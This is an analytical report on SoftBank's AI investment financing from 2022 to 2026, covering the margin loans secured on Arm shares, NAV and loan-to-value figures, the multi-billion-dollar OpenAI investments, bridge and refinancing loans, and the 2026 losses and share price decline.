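SoftBank was borrowing against Arm long before the listing. In early 2022 it asked banks that wanted a role in the offering to underwrite a margin loan, which is secured by shares and can require repayment or more collateral if their price falls. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group Lines Up 11 Lenders for Arm’s $8 Billion Loan* named JPMorgan, Barclays and Goldman Sachs among the lenders. SoftBank increased the loan to $8.5 billion in June 2022 and pledged almost all of Arm's shares.

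Lenders cannot easily value or sell unlisted shares, so the banks wanted further protection, and Arm agreed to guarantee the debt under certain conditions. One condition, according to Arm's accounts as quoted in *Arm could be on the hook for $8.5bn of Softbank debt* (Manners, 2023), was Arm's failure to list within 18 months of March 31, 2022. Arm began trading on September 14, 2023, about two weeks before that deadline. SoftBank therefore had a pressing reason to list Arm that autumn that was unrelated to the AI boom or Son's speech.

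SoftBank had to repay the loan and release Arm from the guarantee before the offering could close. On August 19 it arranged a replacement, again for up to $8.5 billion. The listing improved the terms but did not at first increase how much SoftBank could borrow against Arm. SoftBank now pledged 75.01% of Arm instead of nearly all of it, and Arm no longer guaranteed the debt. At the offer price, the pledged shares were worth $39.2 billion, more than four times the loan. SoftBank kept another 15% of Arm unpledged, which it could not have done without buying the fund's stake.

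SoftBank took out larger loans later, as Arm's share price rose. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Seeks $5 Billion Margin Loan Backed by Arm Stock* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company was seeking $5 billion against Arm shares to invest in OpenAI. Analysts warned that its recent deals were bringing it close to its 25% LTV limit, according to Capacity. Before the end of the year it completed a two-year, $20 billion loan secured on Arm shares, IFR wrote. The new loan probably absorbed the older ones, so adding the sums would double-count them. In September 2026 Insider Monkey's *SoftBank Is Raising $11 Billion for OpenAI* put the facility at $25 billion, about three times the amount arranged for the listing.

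SoftBank's attempt to borrow against its OpenAI shares shows how much a listing helps. *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that talks on a $10 billion loan secured on the unlisted shares stalled until SoftBank offered a corporate guarantee. The banks had asked for similar reassurance in 2022, when Arm was unlisted. SoftBank obtained the OpenAI loan in August 2026. *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (金融界, 2026) quoted S&P Global Ratings analyst Makiko Yoshimura, who considered Arm's credit standing solid but OpenAI's very fragile.

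Borrowing against its Arm shares let SoftBank raise money without giving up shares or control, but it also made SoftBank more dependent on Arm's share price. A sharp fall could force it to find cash or collateral while its other AI holdings were also losing value. In a default, the lenders under the 2023 loan could have seized three quarters of Arm.

### A market price for NAV

Until Arm listed in September 2023, its value in SoftBank's NAV was an estimate. Afterwards it followed the share price, which had more than doubled from $51 by May 2024. Arm's business had grown much less. In fiscal 2023 its revenue rose 13.6% and its royalties slipped slightly, while license revenue, an early sign of future royalties, rose 38.5%. Investors were mostly paying for what they expected AI to do for Arm.

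Trading in a small part of the company set Arm's share price. SoftBank used that price to value its 90% stake, which it could not have sold quickly without driving the price down. But net asset value (NAV) and the loan-to-value ratio (LTV) do not depend on a sale, and they determine how much SoftBank can borrow under its own rules. The amount it could borrow and invest before LTV reached 25% grew from about ¥3 trillion in March 2023 to about ¥6.6 trillion a year later.

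SoftBank keeps the Arm margin loans out of its net debt, as it does with its other borrowing against specific shares, and this lowers its reported LTV. It treats the unpaid part of the $16.1 billion the same way. If the $8.5 billion loan was fully drawn, counting it as ordinary debt would have raised LTV in March 2024 from 8.4% to about 12%, still well below the limit.

SoftBank reported NAV of ¥27.8 trillion at March 31, 2024, up from ¥14.1 trillion a year earlier. LTV fell from 11.0% to 8.4% even though net debt grew by ¥0.8 trillion to ¥2.6 trillion. Arm made up ¥14.4 trillion of the ¥30.3 trillion in holdings, and without it LTV would have been about 16%.

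Goto wrote that Arm had largely driven the rise in NAV, and a rough calculation supports him. If Arm's value in March 2023 was between the $32 billion SoftBank paid in 2016 and the $64.4 billion implied by the August purchase, SoftBank's 75% stake, minus the loan secured on it, was worth ¥2.1 trillion to ¥5.3 trillion at the exchange rate of the time. Arm would then have added ¥9 trillion to ¥12 trillion over the year, partly because the yen weakened. That is two thirds to nine tenths of the ¥13.7 trillion increase in NAV.

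## Where the money went, 2023 to 2026

SoftBank's spending barely changed in the year after Son's speech. It invested nearly $4 billion in fiscal 2023, but $44.0 billion in fiscal 2025, when almost three quarters went to OpenAI. By October 2026 SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into the company.

### A slow restart

On August 8, 2023, Goto presented SoftBank's first results since Son's June 21 speech. He said the company was "timidly" restarting investment, which Bridge (2023) used in the headline *SoftBank reports mixed quarter, says 'timidly' restarting investment*. Mathews (2023), in *SoftBank deprioritizes speed, goes all in on A.I*, quoted a similar remark: "We've been carefully restarting our investment activities." Both reported $1.8 billion in investments for April to June, which Bridge compared with about $500 million over the previous three quarters. Son spoke nine days before the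 quarter ended, so SoftBank had probably made most of these investments before he announced the offensive.

The figures in SoftBank Group's written results add up to $2.4 billion rather than $1.8 billion, with $1.58 billion from the Vision Funds and ¥120.0 billion (about $0.85 billion) from the parent and its wholly owned subsidiaries. In AllMind AI's *Q1 2024 SoftBank Group Corp Earnings Call*, a garbled machine transcript, Goto seems to split the $1.8 billion evenly between the funds and the parent. If so, the two totals differ mainly in the amount from the funds. Goto may have counted only newly approved investments, while the written results counted everything the funds paid out. The same difference had produced conflicting figures in 2022.

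The annual totals need similar care, because they cover different parts of the group:

| Period | Invested | Who invested |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | $44.3 billion | Vision Funds |
| Fiscal 2022 | $3.1 billion | Vision Funds |
| April to June 2023 | $1.58 billion | Vision Funds |
| April to June 2023 | about $0.85 billion | Parent and wholly owned subsidiaries |
| Fiscal 2023 | nearly $4 billion | "We", in Goto's words |
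| Fiscal 2025 | $44.0 billion | SoftBank, including whole companies it bought |

If Goto's "we" meant both the parent and the funds, SoftBank invested only $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion per quarter after June 2023, less than half as much as in the quarter before. These figures exclude the $16.1 billion that SoftBank promised Vision Fund 1 for the fund's Arm shares. That was by far the largest commitment of the year, but it moved an existing holding within the group.

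At the end of June 2023, SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio was 8%, the lowest in its history, and its cash position was almost ¥6 trillion. Goto conceded at the briefing that people might say he was not doing his job because he was too cautious. He said that, as chief financial officer, he wanted to move into offense mode carefully and selectively.

### What counted as AI

Govil, the Vision Funds' finance chief, said at the same briefing that the funds wanted companies "focused on next-generation AI with high growth potential". Mathews reported Goto as saying that the investment committee had probably focused on speed three years earlier.

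The new criterion still admitted a wide range of businesses. Goto described generative AI as only one of many kinds of AI, and his map of the field included logistics and financial technology. His examples of new investments came from logistics. In his 2024 report, he named logistics, robotics and autonomous driving as areas where SoftBank had looked for opportunities. These were reasonable places to apply AI, but they did not address the criticism that SoftBank had missed the companies building the large models.

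The funds also had fewer people to find deals. Govil confirmed that the funds had laid off staff in the spring of 2023, after an earlier round in September 2022. He called the unit "right-sized" but gave no number. A source had told Reuters that the cuts could reach 30%. Within two years, most new money invested through Vision Fund 2 would go to a single company.

### OpenAI outgrows the fund

Press reports linked SoftBank with OpenAI as early as September 2023. Vision Fund 2 first bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024, when investors valued the company at $157 billion. *SoftBank profits soar to $32bn as OpenAI bet bears fruit* (Chiou, 2026) put SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI at $34.6 billion by March 2026, with $32.4 billion of that invested in the previous twelve months and the remaining $2.2 billion before April 2025.

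SoftBank made its first very large commitment in March 2025, when it led a $40 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Its share was to be $30 billion. SoftBank could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not adopt a for-profit structure by the end of the year, according to Kaohoon International's *SoftBank Delivers Robust Q2 Earnings*. OpenAI completed the change on October 28. A nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, but investors, including Vision Fund 2, now held shares in a for-profit corporation. SoftBank confirmed that it would pay $22.5 billion in December through the fund.

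On February 27, 2026, SoftBank promised to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. It paid in three installments of $10 billion, on April 1, July 1 and October 1, again through Vision Fund 2, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円* (2026), which drew on SoftBank's filings. The last payment brought SoftBank's total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%.

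By June 2023 Vision Fund 2 had spent $52 billion on some 270 companies, which were then worth only $33 billion. It has since spent more on OpenAI alone than it had on all those companies. The fund had close to $5 billion available in May 2023, so SoftBank had to raise almost all the money for OpenAI itself and would bear any loss.

At the end of March 2026, SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $79.6 billion, $45.0 billion more than it had paid. JBizNews' *Full Transcript* of the May results briefing gives the Vision Funds' cumulative gain as 45.7 billion, presumably in dollars. If both figures are right, nearly all of that gain came from OpenAI, and the funds' other investments since 2017 had together roughly broken even. At least by SoftBank's valuations, this bore out Son's 2023 argument that one or two smash hits could pay for everything else.

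The gain then stopped growing. By September 30, 2026, SoftBank had paid $54.6 billion for a stake it valued at $99.6 billion, so its gain was still $45.0 billion. The $20 billion it had invested in April and July had not yet added to that gain.

### Data centers, chips and robots

SoftBank's other large investments were also in a few businesses that it wanted to control or work with closely. In January 2025 Son, OpenAI and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers, at the White House, and Son became its chairman, according to 虎嗅网's *孙正义，又悬了* (2026). The $500 billion is a target for the whole venture, not SoftBank's spending so far. SoftBank bought the chip designer Ampere in fiscal 2025 and completed the $3.1 billion purchase of DigitalBridge, which invests in data centers and telecoms towers, on September 30, 2026. It is also planning a data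 center campus in Ohio, due to open in 2028, and building in Texas. China blocked SoftBank's $5.4 billion deal for the robotics business of the engineering group ABB in November 2026, as Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026) reported.

### Borrowing first, refinancing later

In SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, Goto explained that SoftBank pays for purchases with short-term bridge loans and later replaces them with longer-term funding, because the best time to buy one asset is rarely the best time to sell another. In fiscal 2025 it arranged $15.0 billion in bridge loans and raised another $49.6 billion by selling holdings and issuing bonds. It sold its Nvidia shares for $5.83 billion in October 2025, partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). It also sold shares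 in the American telecoms company T-Mobile.

For the $30 billion promised in 2026, SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan that was due in March 2027. It borrowed $30 billion of this in April and July and repaid it all by September 15. But it did so largely with other debt:

- about 20 banks lent $11.87 billion for two years, more than the $10 billion SoftBank had first sought, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026);
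- a prepaid forward contract on all its shares in the American chipmaker Intel brought in $7.35 billion;
- lenders increased the margin loan on Arm shares by $5 billion.

SoftBank paid the October installment with foreign-currency bonds it had issued in September. Vision Fund 2 had received its $10 billion loan secured by OpenAI shares in August. The refinancing removed a large repayment due in March 2027 but did not reduce what SoftBank owed by close to $30 billion.

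Goto prefers borrowing against shares to selling them because a sale gives up any later gain. But the Intel contract also gave up part of the later gain. Intel's share price rose after SoftBank signed the contract, and SoftBank booked a ¥321.9 billion loss on it, which offset almost a third of its gain on the shares.

### A record profit and a sudden loss

SoftBank lost ¥559.4 billion on its investments in fiscal 2023, the first year of its shift to offense, then gained ¥3,701.1 billion in fiscal 2024 and ¥7,286.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026). OpenAI accounted for ¥6,730.4 billion, or 92%, of the fiscal 2025 gain, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group's FY 2025 Net Profit Hits Japan Record* (2026). Net profit that year reached ¥5.0 trillion, the highest ever for a Japanese company.

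SoftBank's quarterly profits were high when OpenAI's valuation rose and modest when it did not. The company earned ¥2.5 trillion in July to September 2025, with ¥2.16 trillion in gains from OpenAI, and ¥248.6 billion in October to December. In January to March 2026 it earned ¥1.83 trillion, again because of OpenAI. In April to June it earned ¥347.3 billion, helped by Intel's rising share price, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Logs 17.7 Pct Net Profit Fall for April-June* (2026).

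From July to September 2026 SoftBank lost ¥1.115 trillion, which left it with a loss of ¥768.0 billion for the half-year. OpenAI's valuation stayed the same while costs grew. Finance costs for the half-year rose from ¥340.0 billion to ¥790.7 billion, and selling and administrative costs rose by ¥751.9 billion, mainly because of pay and share awards in the chip businesses.

SoftBank also lost ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion) on power equipment for American data centers. A subsidiary had paid $9.48 billion to secure generating equipment and the capacity to manufacture it, and then changed its plans. About three quarters of the loss was advance payments that suppliers would not return. SoftBank said the loss was unrelated to the Ohio campus and that it had obtained the right to discounts of up to $2.1 billion on future equipment. Goto said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment in a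 young industry, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). Three years earlier, he had said the lesson of the Vision Funds' losses was to invest slowly and carefully.

### How safe is the balance sheet?

| | March 2023 | March 2024 | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAV | ¥14.1 trillion | ¥27.8 trillion | ¥40.1 trillion | ¥72.3 trillion | ¥59.8 trillion |
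| LTV | 11.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% | 13.0% | 15.9% |
| Net debt | ¥1.7 trillion | ¥2.6 trillion | ¥8.2 trillion | ¥10.8 trillion | ¥11.3 trillion |
| Cash position | ¥5.1 trillion | ¥4.7 trillion | ¥3.5 trillion | ¥2.3 trillion | ¥5.0 trillion |

The net debt figures for 2026 are calculated from NAV and LTV. SoftBank's net debt grew almost sevenfold between March 2023 and September 2026, but its holdings also grew, from about ¥16 trillion to ¥71 trillion, so LTV stayed below the 25% limit. With debt unchanged, however, a 36% fall in the holdings would have pushed LTV to 25% in September 2026, compared with a fall of more than half in March 2023.

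The September figures also make SoftBank's finances look stronger than they were. On October 1, SoftBank paid OpenAI $10 billion, which reduced its cash position by about ¥1.6 trillion and would have raised LTV to almost 18%. LTV also leaves out $25 billion borrowed against Arm shares, $10 billion against OpenAI shares and $7.35 billion against Intel shares. Including this borrowing would raise the September figure from 15.9% to about 23%, before the October payment. By late November, after technology shares fell, 虎嗅网 put SoftBank's LTV, as usually calculated, at about 20%.

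S&P rates SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade. It raised SoftBank to that rating in May 2024, a month after the Japanese agency JCR raised its own rating from A- to A. On July 16, 2026, S&P kept the BB+ rating and changed its outlook from negative to stable, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定”* (2026). This was soon after SoftBank's net asset value reached ¥72.3 trillion and before the losses and share price falls of the autumn.

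### The shares fall

On June 1, 2026, SoftBank overtook Toyota as Japan's most valuable company, with a market value of ¥48.8 trillion. By October 22 that value had halved. Business Standard's *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow* (2026) attributed the fall to borrowing costs, the risks of debt funding and competition in AI.

On November 20, SoftBank's shares fell 14.48% to ¥3,025, their worst day since August 2024, amid a wider sell-off of AI stocks in Asia. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had listed in New York the day before. On November 18, Son called his failure to invest in Anthropic "one of my mistakes", according to International Business Times' *SoftBank Loses 14.5% In Worst Day Since 2024* (2026). He had met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and admired him, but SoftBank had already begun investing in OpenAI and was reluctant to pursue a second company.

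SoftBank's market value was now about ¥17 trillion, less than a third of its September net asset value (NAV). NAV had presumably also fallen since September, but the gap was far wider than in March 2023, when the shares traded 46% below NAV. The shares fell another 15% on November 25, to ¥2,692, after Arm's share price fell, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026).

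### Concentration and circular financing

In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026) noted that SoftBank increasingly relied on OpenAI, which faced stronger competition and was reportedly missing its highest internal targets. 虎嗅网 argued that Son, at 69, was in a worse position than after the internet crash of 2000, because his risks were more concentrated, his debts heavier and his assets slower to produce income. The delay in OpenAI's stock market listing strengthens this argument, because SoftBank's OpenAI shares will be hard to sell until the company lists. Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 while OpenAI dealt with safety concerns. In early December, *Softbank-Aktie* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue was well behind plan and had barely grown since the end of September.

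SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, minus the loan secured on it, made up only about a fifth of its holdings in September, so 虎嗅网's claim that Son has staked nearly everything on OpenAI is an exaggeration. But the other holdings offer limited protection, because the value of Arm, the other main source of growth in net asset value, also depends on investors' hopes for AI and could fall at the same time as OpenAI's.

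The financing is also partly circular. SoftBank borrowed against its OpenAI shares while buying more of them, and it is building data centers in a venture with OpenAI. If OpenAI struggled, SoftBank could lose value on its shares, face demands from lenders and have less use for its data centers, all at the same time. Goto wants to finance the data centers with loans that only the projects must repay. In principle, SoftBank could then lose no more than the equity it puts in, though the power equipment loss showed that this can still be a lot of money.

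Goto argues that interest on SoftBank's debt as a whole is simply the cost of investment capital and that the company's returns have far exceeded it. He cites Alibaba and Arm, which are SoftBank's two best examples, but Vision Fund 2 had lost more than a third of its money by June 2023. The parent's investment business incurred about ¥670 billion in finance and related costs in the six months to September 2026, some of it from repaying the bridge loan early. At that rate, the OpenAI stake would have to gain nearly 8% a year to cover the cost on its own.

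Goto also maintains that SoftBank cannot fully control NAV but can directly control LTV. This is only partly true, since LTV rises whenever the holdings lose value. SoftBank can, however, control its debt by selling assets or investing less. In November 2026 it said it would continue its long-term AI strategy but signaled that it would pursue new AI investments less aggressively.
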